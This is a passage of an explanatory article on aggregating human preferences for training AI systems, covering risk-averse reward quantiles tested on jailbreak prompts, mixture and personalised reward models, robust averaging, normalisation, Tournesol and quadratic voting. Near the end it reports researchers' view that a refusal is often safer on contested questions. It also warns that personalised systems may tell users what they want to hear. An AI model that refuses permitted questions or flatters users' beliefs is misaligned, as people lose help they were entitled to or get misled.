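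With the mean, a gain for one person fully compensates for an equal loss to another. A developer who worries more about bad outcomes can use a lower quantile instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts. Their categorical model did worse when they used its mean, at 32.1%, but using its 0.01 quantile cut the rate to 13.4%, so the improvement came from the cautious rule and not from predicting a distribution alone. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed at 66.2%.

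Caution doesn't always help minorities, though. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility and 20% gain 10, the 0.01 quantile is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so the cautious rule leaves it out. A normal curve makes the problem worse. It is symmetric, so the large gains for a few students widen it in both directions. With the correct mean and a standard deviation of 4.4, its 0.01 quantile is about −9, although nobody loses more than 1.

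Dorka uses a smoother rule that averages −e^(−λr) over the predicted rewards r, where a larger λ gives more weight to low rewards. If λ is 2, an answer that half of people rate 0 and half rate 1 is worth the same as one that everybody rates 0.28. A language model trained with this rule had higher predicted rewards at the lower quantiles than one trained on the mean, and a similar average reward. Dorka measured both with the reward model used in training, so the result doesn't show that people would have found fewer answers terrible.

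Wang and colleagues tested a milder penalty, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. When the diffusion model chose among 32 answers to problems with checkable solutions, its score rose from 57.64 to 57.80, a gain too small to matter much in practice.

A lower quantile can also describe a system's outputs instead of people's opinions. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve chosen quantiles of the rewards that a language model's outputs receive, so that the model produces fewer very bad outputs. This would help if one output in 100 is terrible for everyone, but it might not help a group who dislike every output, because an ordinary reward model may score all those outputs highly.

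The reward model can also abstain when the distributions for two answers overlap too much. When the diffusion model skipped the 30% of RMB's helpfulness comparisons it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. On the problems with checkable solutions, skipping 30% raised the average score by 2.8 points. Because those problems have right answers, the spread there probably reflected the model's own mistakes, not differences in values. Wang and colleagues didn't compare this with a scalar model that abstains when two scores are close, which would do the same thing with less compute.

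The developer still has to decide what to do with the skipped cases. Human reviewers could judge them, but that would take time, and the reviewers might disagree too. Dropping the cases from training would take less work, but the language model would then get no feedback on many of the questions that divide people.

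## How can a model learn groups or individuals instead of one average person?

A model can divide judgments into groups and learn separate preferences for each group, or estimate a separate set of tastes for each person. It can also learn several reward functions that together reproduce how people split, without identifying who holds which view. These methods use data such as longer rankings, several choices by the same person, or several people's votes on the same pair, which are richer than one pairwise choice from each anonymous person.

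### Finding groups by expectation-maximisation

A mixture model describes a population as several groups, each with its own preferences. Developers don't know those preferences or who belongs to each group, so expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess about the groups and alternates between two steps. It uses the groups' estimated preferences to work out who probably belongs to each one, then uses those memberships to update the preference estimates.

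Suppose four annotators each compare five pairs of answers, where each pair has a gentle answer and a blunt one. We guess that there are two equally large groups. Members of the "gentle" group choose the gentle answer 60% of the time, and members of the "blunt" group choose it 40% of the time. Noah chose the gentle answer four times out of five. The probability of his exact choices is 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.0518 if he belongs to the gentle group and 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.0154 if he belongs to the blunt group. The probability that he is in the gentle group is therefore 0.0518/(0.0518 + 0.0154), or 77%.

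The next step refits each group, counting each person's answers in proportion to their membership. The gentle group's new rate is

(0.88 × 5 + 0.77 × 4 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.12 × 0) / (5 × (0.88 + 0.77 + 0.60 + 0.12)) = 78%.

The same calculation gives 33% for the blunt group, and the gentle group's share of the population rises to 59%. The second round starts from these numbers.

| Annotator | Gentle answers out of five | Probability of being in the gentle group, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
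|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 5 | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Noah | 4 | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| Omar | 3 | 60% | 67% | 88% |
| Petra | 0 | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

After a few more rounds, Mia, Noah and Omar form a group that chooses the gentle answer about 80% of the time, and Petra is alone in a group that never does.

A round of EM never makes the observed answers less probable under the model, but EM can still converge to a poor solution, and different starting guesses can lead to different groups. If both groups started with the same rate, every membership would stay at 50%, so the groups would never separate.

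With language models, the refitting step trains a separate model for each group and weights each judgment by the probability that it belongs to that group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes recent versions of direct preference optimization that work this way, including the method that Chidambaram and colleagues tested on choices among two and three answers.

### MoPLEx

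*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies EM to rankings of several answers. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best answer with probabilities proportional to the answers' strengths, then picks the best of the rest in the same way until all are ranked. If three answers have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Each group has its own small set of extra weights, added to a shared language model.

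Rankings of fewer than 2k answers can't always identify k groups, so MoPLEx makes the rankings longer. Before training, the base language model writes extra answers, and MoPLEx places them all below the original ones without ranking them against each other. In a test, models trained on the original rankings scored over 81% of such answers below the existing ones and put none in the top two.

Longer rankings can provably identify the groups, but the proof depends on how often each group would rank the generated answers first. Nobody judges those answers, and MoPLEx always ranks them last. The proof therefore doesn't show that MoPLEx will find the true groups, so the experiments matter more.

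The experiments used two datasets with known groups. In UltraFeedback, the "groups" were four criteria for rating the same answers, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the researchers kept only cases where the criteria gave different rankings. In Persona, the groups were 12 synthetic profiles that differed in age, sex and race. The rival mixture methods, including Chidambaram and colleagues' method and MaxMin-RLHF, used pairwise comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF also chooses one policy for all groups.

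| Test | MoPLEx | Best rival mixture | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right group, UltraFeedback | 70.9% | 27.2% | – |
| Finding the right group, Persona | 57.1% | 19.6% | – |
| Predicting which answer ranks higher, UltraFeedback | 75.0% | 60.6% | 63.3% |
| Predicting which answer ranks higher, Persona | 76.4% | 53.2% | 57.7% |

Guessing would find the right group 25% of the time in UltraFeedback, so the rival mixtures had learned almost nothing about the groups there. MoPLEx predicted UltraFeedback rankings with 75.0% accuracy, which fell to 65.5% with one group instead of four and to 70.7% without the generated answers. However, the best single model was more accurate than MoPLEx at predicting truthfulness rankings (74.5% versus 70.5%).

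The Persona result is harder to interpret. Each judgment is one pairwise comparison with only two possible outcomes, so if 12 equally common profiles had all judged the same pairs, no method could match more than 17% of the comparisons to the right profile. MoPLEx's 57% must therefore depend partly on differences between the prompts or answers that came with each profile.

The evaluation also uses each test ranking to infer its group, then checks how well that group's model predicts the same ranking. Predicting a new user's next choice would be harder, because the model couldn't use that choice to pick the group.

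### Are the groups real?

The developer must choose the number of groups for MoPLEx in advance. On Persona, its accuracy rose from 65.2% with four groups to 69.6% with eight and 76.4% with 12, but only to 76.7% with 16. Adding groups until accuracy levelled off would have given roughly the right number. A real population may have no right number, but EM still returns as many groups as the developer requests. Even if all four annotators in the example had the same 60% chance of choosing the gentle answer, there would be a 4% chance that at least one of them chose the blunt answer every time, as Petra did.

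MoPLEx also groups rankings rather than people, so it may put two rankings by the same person in different groups. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped real annotators, using judgments of summaries from the Reddit TL;DR dataset, which records who made each judgment. They learned a list of numbers for each of 21 annotators, split the annotators into two groups by the similarity of their lists, and trained a reward model for each group. These models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody. All three are barely better than guessing, and the study gives no margins of error.

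The study's evidence that some annotators resemble each other is also weak. The study describes each annotator with eight numbers and lists seven pairs of annotators whose similarity was above 0.7 or below −0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1. But about seven of the 210 possible pairs would be that similar or opposed even if the numbers were random.

Developers could run a better test by inferring the groups from half of each person's choices and checking whether they help predict the other half. They could then shuffle the choices between people and repeat the test. If the groups inferred from shuffled choices helped just as much, the original groups would probably be due to chance.

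### A vector of tastes for each person

People may differ gradually, without forming groups. A developer can then estimate a vector of weights for each person on a shared set of features, as in mixed logit. Liu and colleagues connect personal reward models to random-effects models, the older statistical family that includes mixed logit.

A model with a short list of features is called low-rank. Suppose 1,000 people each have a utility for each of 10,000 answers, or 10 million utilities in total. With five features, the developer can compute all of them from five numbers per person and five per answer, so only 55,000 numbers have to be estimated. A new person then needs to make only enough comparisons to estimate five weights. But the model can't represent a taste that none of the five features captures. If developers learn the features from pooled data, they are most likely to miss disagreements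 that involve few people.

Variational preference learning infers a vector for each person without needing a fixed list of features. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), an encoder network reads several comparisons by the same person and produces a normal distribution over that person's vector. The reward model then scores each answer using the prompt, the answer and a vector drawn from this distribution. For a new user, the encoder reads a few of their comparisons, and neither network needs retraining. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) used only the mean of the distribution when evaluating the method, so the same comparisons always gave the same vector.

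Training maximises

average log-probability of the person's choices − β × KL divergence from the prior.

The prior is a standard normal distribution, the model's starting distribution for a person before it has data on their choices. KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for that person is from the prior, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the normal prior does to rare tastes

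The penalty is larger for unusual positions, so the model needs more comparisons to place someone there. If z is a single number and the person's distribution has a standard deviation of 1, centring it on m gives a KL divergence of m²/2, which is 0.5 at position 1 and 8 at position 4. Suppose placing someone correctly raises the predicted probability of each of their choices from 50% to 95%. Each comparison then adds log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64, to the log-likelihood. If β is 1, one comparison is enough to outweigh the penalty at position 1, but position 4 requires 13.

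People's utilities can follow any distribution even when the prior is a bell curve, because the reward model can learn any mapping from positions to rewards. For example, two equally large camps could occupy the left and right halves of the curve. A group of 1% fits only in the tail or in a narrow slice of the curve, and the penalty is high in both places. Some of this penalty is reasonable, since a few odd answers are more likely to come from an ordinary person than from someone with very rare tastes.

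The same prior also affects the language model, because developers train it to follow the personal rewards using vectors drawn from the prior instead of from real users. Draws far from the centre are rare, so the language model gets little training for people whose vectors are unusual.

Sometimes the vectors stop carrying any information, a failure called posterior collapse. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder separated two types of user in a simple dataset about pets, but put all users in a single cluster when more varied data contained two or four types. The reward model had learned to predict choices from the prompt and answers alone, so it gave each answer the same reward for every user. This affects people with minority preferences most, because a shared reward mostly follows the majority.

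Kim and Kim also describe a way to detect collapse. They reverse all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. In a working model, the centre of the imaginary user's distribution has the opposite sign to the original user's, but in a collapsed model it hardly moves. Their method adds a penalty that pushes the two centres to opposite sides, then transforms each person's normal distribution into a more flexible shape that can be skewed or have several peaks. They report less collapse and better predictions.

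*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normal prior with a mixture of other users' distributions. Each user's device learns which of those users to give more weight. When users have supplied little data, the penalty for departing from the prior outweighs the evidence from their choices and pulls their vectors back towards the prior. With the mixture, it pulls them towards similar people, so somebody with a rare taste benefits if at least a few others share it.

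The same method divides users into equally large clusters and trains each user's vector to move towards the centre of its cluster, so well-separated clusters are weak evidence of real groups. Equal sizes are also a problem for minorities. With two clusters, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have to share a cluster with another 45%.

### Learning tastes from examples in the prompt

In-context reward adaptation trains one model on many people's choices. To predict a new person's preferences, the model reads a few examples of that person's choices in its input, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified version of this method, if given only pairwise choices, makes errors about some people even with unlimited examples.

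The simplified model averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by numbers learned in training. Suppose two answers always differ by one unit of gentleness, and we count each gentle choice as +1 and each blunt choice as −1. Someone with a weight of 1 on gentleness has an average of 0.46, and someone with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. If the model is trained on people with a weight of 1, it learns to multiply the average by about 2.16, so it estimates the second person's weight as 2.1 instead of 4. It then predicts that this person chooses the gentle answer 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

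Sun and colleagues prove that the simplified model cannot adapt to new people from pairwise choices. They say the same is true of expressive models, but their proof does not cover those. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited choices by one person on sufficiently varied pairs determine that person's weights, so a model that could correct for the flattening would recover them.

One way to account for differences between people is to add response times, which indicate how strong a preference is under the drift-diffusion model. In a synthetic test, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in training, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for people like those in training.

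They also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. When predicting the choices of participants left out of training, the model got 63.1% right after 16 examples of choices alone, and 70.5% when the examples included response times. With four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%. The model also used participants' earlier ratings of every food as features, so it had more information about each person than those examples alone, whereas a chatbot wouldn't have a new user's ratings of every possible answer.

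### Ensembles that match the votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train several reward functions and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. They do this without assigning people to groups or estimating individual tastes. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer one answer to the other, the functions that score it higher should have a total weight of 0.6.

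Many different ensembles can match the same pairwise votes, because the votes don't determine the underlying distribution of preferences. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any matching ensemble and don't claim that its reward functions correspond to real groups.

They prove that a small ensemble can be enough. The error is the average squared gap between the ensemble's split and the population's, and a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep it at or below ε, however many people there are. To see why, suppose we draw k people at random and use their reward functions. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the expected error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points.

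This proves that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give developers a way to find one, because they can't observe anyone's full reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with exact vote shares, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

Another theorem limits the total weight of reward functions that disagree with almost everyone, and limits how much removing them can worsen calibration. But the guarantee is weak when opinion is very divided. In MultiPref, where the average comparison splits 63 to 37, the theorem applies only to functions that disagree with a random person at least 74% of the time. Removing outliers is also partly an ethical choice, because a function that usually disagrees with the population may accurately represent a small group.

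In practice, they train the first reward function on the vote shares, train each new function on the errors that remain, and then adjust all the weights. They tried up to eight functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and also PersonalLLM, where the votes come from other reward models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had lower error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

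Beating the best single reward function is easy on some of the datasets. The comparison assumes that a single function always predicts that everyone prefers the same answer, which gives a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, when people split 60 to 40. An equally weighted ensemble of any reward function and its exact reverse would predict an even split for every pair, with an error of only 0.01 here. This meaningless ensemble beats the best single function whenever the average minority share is above 25%. That share was 37% in MultiPref and 26% in HelpSteer2, so the results for PersonalLLM (24%) and Reddit TL;DR (16%) are more impressive. A single Bradley–Terry model that predicts probabilities could also match a 60–40 split, but the experiments didn't include one.

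The functions in each ensemble ranked new answers quite differently. These differences could reflect distinct points of view, but inaccurate reward functions would also disagree.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Data from each person | A new user | Number of groups | Evidence that groups are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | One ranking, preferably long | Needs a ranking to find their group | Developer sets it | It recovered known criteria and synthetic profiles, but not natural groups |
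| Variational preference learning | Several comparisons | The encoder reads a few of their comparisons | None needed | Clusters of vectors, which training can create or erase |
| In-context reward adaptation | 4 to 16 choices in the food test, plus ratings | The model reads examples of their choices | None needed | It makes no claim about natural groups |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | One vote is enough, but each pair needs several voters | They choose a version of the system or receive one at random | Add functions until the error on new prompts stops falling | None, because many ensembles fit the same votes |

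A service whose users return often can collect enough choices from each one to learn a personal vector. If most users are anonymous or visit once, a calibrated ensemble is more practical because it doesn't need any individual's history. A mixture is most useful when there are independent reasons to expect a few distinct groups.

### Objections to personalisation

Grouping people can lead to stereotyping. Li and colleagues warn in the MoPLEx paper that their method might learn false associations between preferences and demographic groups. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They also cite evidence that language models told to adopt a viewpoint often give stereotyped answers, which is a concern for methods that describe the user in a prompt.

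Grouping people by their own choices instead of their age, sex or nationality can reduce the risk of stereotyping, but these groups can mislead too. If most people who like blunt answers also share a political opinion, a model may assume that everyone who likes blunt answers holds it. Estimating the probability that a person belongs to each group, instead of assigning them to one, limits the damage when there is little evidence about them. Letting users see and correct what the system has inferred would help more.

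Personalisation also requires data that people may want to keep private. Koo and colleagues' method uses federated learning, in which each user's device trains on that user's choices without sharing them, so no central database of choices is needed. But the server still collects each user's average taste vector, and other users' devices need a summary of that user's distribution for their own priors. A vector that describes someone's tastes well enough to personalise answers may also reveal something about their politics or religion.

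The most serious objection is that a system that learns what people like may keep telling them what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues reply that a small ensemble of reward functions limits this, because it offers a few broad points of view instead of one tailored to each user. The system can also show answers from several reward functions together, or combine them into one balanced answer. But if users pick the version they like, each version could still become an echo chamber, even if there are only four.

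The risk of personalisation depends on which preferences the system follows. Always giving short answers to a user who prefers them does little harm, but telling a user that a vaccine is dangerous because they prefer to hear it could harm them. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the population's views, though they warn that a seemingly neutral answer can have a hidden slant.

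## How should preferences be averaged when a few people care far more than the rest?

How to average preferences depends on why those few people gave such extreme answers, and on whether we want to maximise average utility at all. The ordinary mean counts a grave harm in full, but one mistaken or dishonest answer can reverse its sign. Averages that limit the influence of extreme answers prevent this, but they give very little weight to someone who really has far more at stake than others.

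### Four averages of the same answers

Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot should add calorie counts to every recipe. It asks 1,000 people how much better or worse this would be for them. All but one answer +1, and the other answers −5,000. We assume for now that they all use the same scale.

The mean is (999 − 5,000)/1,000, or about −4, so calorie counts lower average utility. The median is +1. A 5% trimmed mean drops the lowest 50 and highest 50 answers and averages the rest, which also gives +1. For a median of means, the company randomly divides people into ten groups of 100, takes the mean of each group, and takes the median of the ten means. Nine groups have a mean of +1 and the tenth has a mean of about −49, so the result is +1.

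An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of answers that someone would have to change to push the result as far as they like.

| Estimator | Result | Breakdown point with 1,000 people | What it estimates in a skewed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4 | One person | Average utility |
| Median | +1 | Half of them | The middle person's utility |
| 5% trimmed mean | +1 | 51 people, or about 5% | The average of the middle 90% |
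| Median of ten means | +1 | Five people, if they are in different groups | The typical group mean, which approaches average utility as the groups grow |

If one person in 1,000 in the whole population is at −5,000, the median and the 5% trimmed mean will stay at +1 however many people the company asks. But with 10,000 people in each group, the median of ten means would be close to −4, because a typical group would include about ten people at −5,000.

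If the 1,000 people are the chatbot's only users, the mean is their exact average utility, and replacing it with the median would be an ethical decision to give the extreme answer less weight. If they are a sample from millions of users, there is also a statistical problem, because finding one person at −5,000 among 1,000 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Average utility could therefore be anywhere from +0.9 to −27. Calorie counts raise it only if fewer than one person in 5,001 is at −5,000.

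### Why the sample mean can be unreliable

About 37% of samples of 1,000 people would include no one at −5,000, and every estimator would then give +1. No formula can solve this. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a proof that compares two populations with opposite extremes. Here, the second population could have one person in 1,000 at +5,000 instead of −5,000, for an average of +6. A sample with no extreme answers looks the same in both populations, so any estimate from it is off by at least 5 for one of them.

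A good estimator can still make very large errors less likely. If the population has a standard deviation of σ and we know nothing else about its shape, the best general guarantee for the mean of n answers is essentially that, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

σ/√(nδ).

For normally distributed answers, the error grows only with the square root of log(1/δ). Lugosi and Mendelson call an estimator sub-Gaussian if it achieves this slower growth, up to a constant factor. The median of means and Olivier Catoni's estimator both do so for every distribution with a finite variance. The table gives the guaranteed limits as multiples of the standard error, σ/√n. The figures for Catoni's estimator apply to large samples.

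| Chance of exceeding the limit | Mean, normal data | Mean, any finite variance | Median of means | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 | 10 | 12.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | 1,000 | 21.0 | 5.4 |

The median of means works because the median can be far from the true mean only if at least half the group means are. Each group's mean has at least a 75% chance of being within two of that group's standard errors of the true mean, so with k groups, the chance that the median is further away than that is at most e^(−k/8). The company therefore has to choose the number of groups based on the confidence it wants, such as 37 groups for 99%.

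In the calorie example, the median of means with 37 groups is still +1. Because the standard error is 5, the estimate is guaranteed only to be within about 61 of the true average, which is too imprecise to show whether calorie counts do more good than harm. At 99% confidence, this guarantee is slightly weaker than the ordinary mean's. The median of means is mainly useful when a company makes thousands of such estimates and must avoid a large error in any of them.

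Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of extreme answers gradually. The ordinary mean is the value from which the deviations add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the value from which they add up to zero after being transformed. The transformation multiplies each deviation by a small constant and replaces the result, x, with log(1 + x + x²/2) if it is positive or −log(1 − x + x²/2) if it is negative. Small scaled deviations hardly change, but large ones grow only logarithmically. With the constant set for 99% confidence, the estimate for the calorie example is about −2.5. Setting the constant requires knowing the variance or an upper limit on it, which is difficult when the variance depends on a few rare people.

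Trimming can also produce a good estimate of the mean. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) notes that the trimmed mean achieves sub-Gaussian error for single numbers such as these. However, the share trimmed has to shrink as the sample grows. If it stays at 5%, the method discards the same part of a skewed population however large the sample is.

When the variance is infinite, every method becomes slower. If the average of |x − μ|^1.5 is still finite, the error bound for the median of means shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many people. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate. If the tails are as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's, the population has no mean, so there is no average utility to estimate.

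### What could −5,000 mean?

The person who answered −5,000 may be recovering from an eating disorder, and calorie counts could cause a relapse. They may have meant to type −5. They may use huge numbers for everything they dislike. Or they may be only mildly annoyed by calorie counts and have worked out that −5,000 is enough to outweigh 999 other people.

The company should count an extreme answer that reflects a real risk of relapse, correct one that is a typing error, rescale the answers of someone who always uses huge numbers, and limit the influence of someone who exaggerates. The number is the same in all four cases, so no estimator can determine from it which case applies. The company could learn more by asking the person to confirm the answer, explain it and rate some other features. That wouldn't catch a careful liar, and it is impossible if the survey is anonymous.

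The median removes one incentive to exaggerate, since someone whose answer is already below the median can't lower the median by giving a more extreme answer. But in *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) use worked examples to suggest that, even with the median, people may gain by submitting extreme proposals in online deliberation, where a system summarises participants' views and shows them the summary. This is a hypothesis about incentives, and there is no evidence yet that people act on them.

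Even if everybody knew the risk of relapse was real, they could disagree about what to do. Someone who wants to maximise average utility would leave the calorie counts out, but would add them if 6,000 people were at +1 instead of 999. Anyone who thinks that no number of small conveniences can justify a relapse should therefore object to the mean as well as the median, and may prefer a rule that protects the person who stands to lose most. But counting extreme preferences in full could let a few people with very strong feelings, whom philosophers call utility monsters, decide almost everything.

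Sometimes the company can avoid the dispute by letting each user turn calorie counts off. When one decision has to apply to everyone, the company needs a policy on how to weigh extreme preferences. Otherwise it may adopt one by accident through its training method, since a reward model trained on choices gives firm preferences less weight.

### Giving everyone an equal say

One policy is to rescale people's utilities before averaging them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares several ways to do this. It focuses on a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, but the problem has the same form because each theory's scale, like each person's, has its own arbitrary unit.

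Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for everyone. Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. Suppose the company can add one of 100 features. The 999 people value half of the features, including calorie counts, at +1 and the other half at −1. The remaining person values calorie counts at −5,000 and every other feature at +1 or −1.

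Variance normalisation leaves the 999 people's utilities unchanged because their standard deviation is already 1. The other person's utilities have a standard deviation of about 498, so dividing by it turns −5,000 into −10 and shrinks that person's preferences about the other 99 features to 0.002. Range normalisation, scaled so that the 999 people's utilities again stay the same, turns −5,000 into −2. Under either method, the average utility of calorie counts rises from −4 to about +1.

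Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that range normalisation favours anyone who sorts every option into two extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose possible outcomes run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation treats a lie under the absolutist theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one. It therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

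They defend variance normalisation with a geometric argument. They treat a person's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has n equal coordinates and no influence on the decision. The distance from a person's point to the nearest point with equal coordinates therefore measures how much say that person has. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so giving everyone an equal say means giving everyone the same variance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation.

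A separate argument also leads to variance normalisation, by defining a person's say as how much they can expect to gain from a small increase in their voting weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best statistical method, but don't argue that statistical normalisation is better than other ways of comparing utilities.

The main objection to variance normalisation is that some stakes really are higher. In the calorie example, it counts a relapse as only ten times as important as a mild convenience, which would be a mistake if the aim were to describe how much people care. The method is easier to defend as a rule of fairness adopted despite real differences, or as a convention for people who think such comparisons have no true answer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss all three aims and disagree among themselves about whether an equal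 say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They also consider the reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, which suggests the case for an equal say is stronger for people than for theories.

The result also depends heavily on which options the normalisation covers. If the company considered only whether to add calorie counts, there would be just two options, and every method of this kind would reduce to a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalise across all the decisions that might arise, so that somebody can care more about one decision than about another, though they accept that this is much harder in practice.

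Normalisation doesn't prevent exaggeration either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about research with the same three philosophers, notes that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless one person dictates the outcome. Under variance normalisation, one of the 999 people could pretend to be indifferent to the other 99 features, which would raise the weight of their support for calorie counts from 1 to about 10.

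### How Tournesol limits one person's influence

Tournesol is an online platform whose contributors compare pairs of videos and say which one its recommendation algorithm should show more often. It must score a huge number of videos, most of which few people have judged, so one dishonest contributor could easily determine a video's score. Tournesol's design limits how much any one person can change the scores.

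Tournesol first turns each contributor's comparisons into personal scores with a generalised Bradley–Terry model, which Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, designed for graded answers such as "slightly better" or "much better". If θ is the difference between two videos' scores, the probability of an answer r is proportional to

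f(r) × e^(rθ),

where f is the distribution of answers that we would expect for two equally good videos. If the only answers are "better" and "worse", and f makes them equally likely, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The method also assumes that a contributor's scores come from a normal distribution centred on 0, which pulls them towards 0 when there is little evidence. Fageot and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one best set of scores, and that a video's score never falls when it does better in a comparison. If answers have a maximum strength, one new comparison can change the scores only by a limited amount, which is useful because people often misclick. For example, if the strongest answer is 1 and the normal distribution has a variance of 1, someone who compares a video with three others can't give it a score above 6 or below −6.

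Contributors also use different scales. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that reasonable methods that normalise each person's scores separately can fail when people judge different videos, even if everybody agrees. In the paper's example, the true scores of four videos are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One person scores the first three as −3, −2 and 0, and another scores the last three as 0, 4 and 6. If we set each person's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1, they appear to disagree about both of the videos they share. The paper's method, Mehestan, instead uses the shared videos to align the scales. The gap between those two videos is 2 for the first person and 4 for the second, so halving the second person's scores and then subtracting 2 makes their scores for the shared videos match.

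A quadratically regularised median can then combine the aligned scores. It is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − each person's score|.

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards 0, and L sets how strongly. Allouah and colleagues prove that adding or removing one person's score changes the result by at most L.

Suppose L is 0.1. If a video's only score is −5,000, the mean and the median are both −5,000, but the regularised median is −0.1. If three people each give a video +1, the regularised median is 0.3, and it takes ten such scores to reach +1. With 999 scores of +1 and one of −5,000, the regularised median is also +1. Once enough other people have voted, the method therefore treats someone with a great deal at stake the same way as a troll.

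Allouah and colleagues also describe a way to recover the mean. It calculates the regularised median, moves any score too far from that median to the edge of an allowed range, and averages the scores. The range widens as more people vote. With L still at 0.1, the result for 1,000 people is +0.98. With about 200,000 people and the same share at −5,000, the range is wide enough to include the −5,000 scores, and the result is −4. The 200 people with grave stakes can together move the result a long way, although each of them still can't move it by more than 0.1.

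These limits only restrict individual accounts, so ten coordinated accounts can change a score by up to ten times L, and one person may control all ten. Tournesol's software therefore calculates trust scores from contributors' vouches for each other and then assigns each contributor voting rights.

### Making stronger votes more expensive

Quadratic voting takes the opposite approach, letting people express strong preferences but making them pay to do so. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a version in which people buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v². Surveys that give people a budget of credits use the same pricing rule.

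Suppose each extra vote raises the chance of getting the preferred outcome by 0.2 percentage points. If that outcome is worth u to someone, each vote is worth 0.002u to them. The marginal price of a vote is 2v for someone who already has v votes, so they would keep buying until 2v = 0.002u, which gives v = 0.001u. In the calorie example, each of the 999 people would buy 0.001 votes in favour, and the other person would buy 5 votes against, at a cost of 25. Calorie counts would lose by 4.001 votes, in proportion to the total utility of −4,001.

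If votes had a fixed price instead, anyone who cared enough to buy one would have reason to keep buying. Lalley and Weyl report that squaring is the only cost rule that makes votes proportional to utility in this argument, which assumes that an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result for everyone. They show that this assumption is false when people respond to each other's strategies, but still find that quadratic voting approaches the outcome with the highest total utility as the population grows.

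*Score voting*, in which people rate each option on a scale such as 0 to 10, also records intensity, but people can exaggerate without penalty. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) argues that having to buy votes discourages people from claiming extreme preferences. Doubling one's votes quadruples the price, so a person who only mildly dislikes calorie counts would be worse off buying as many votes as someone who fears a relapse.

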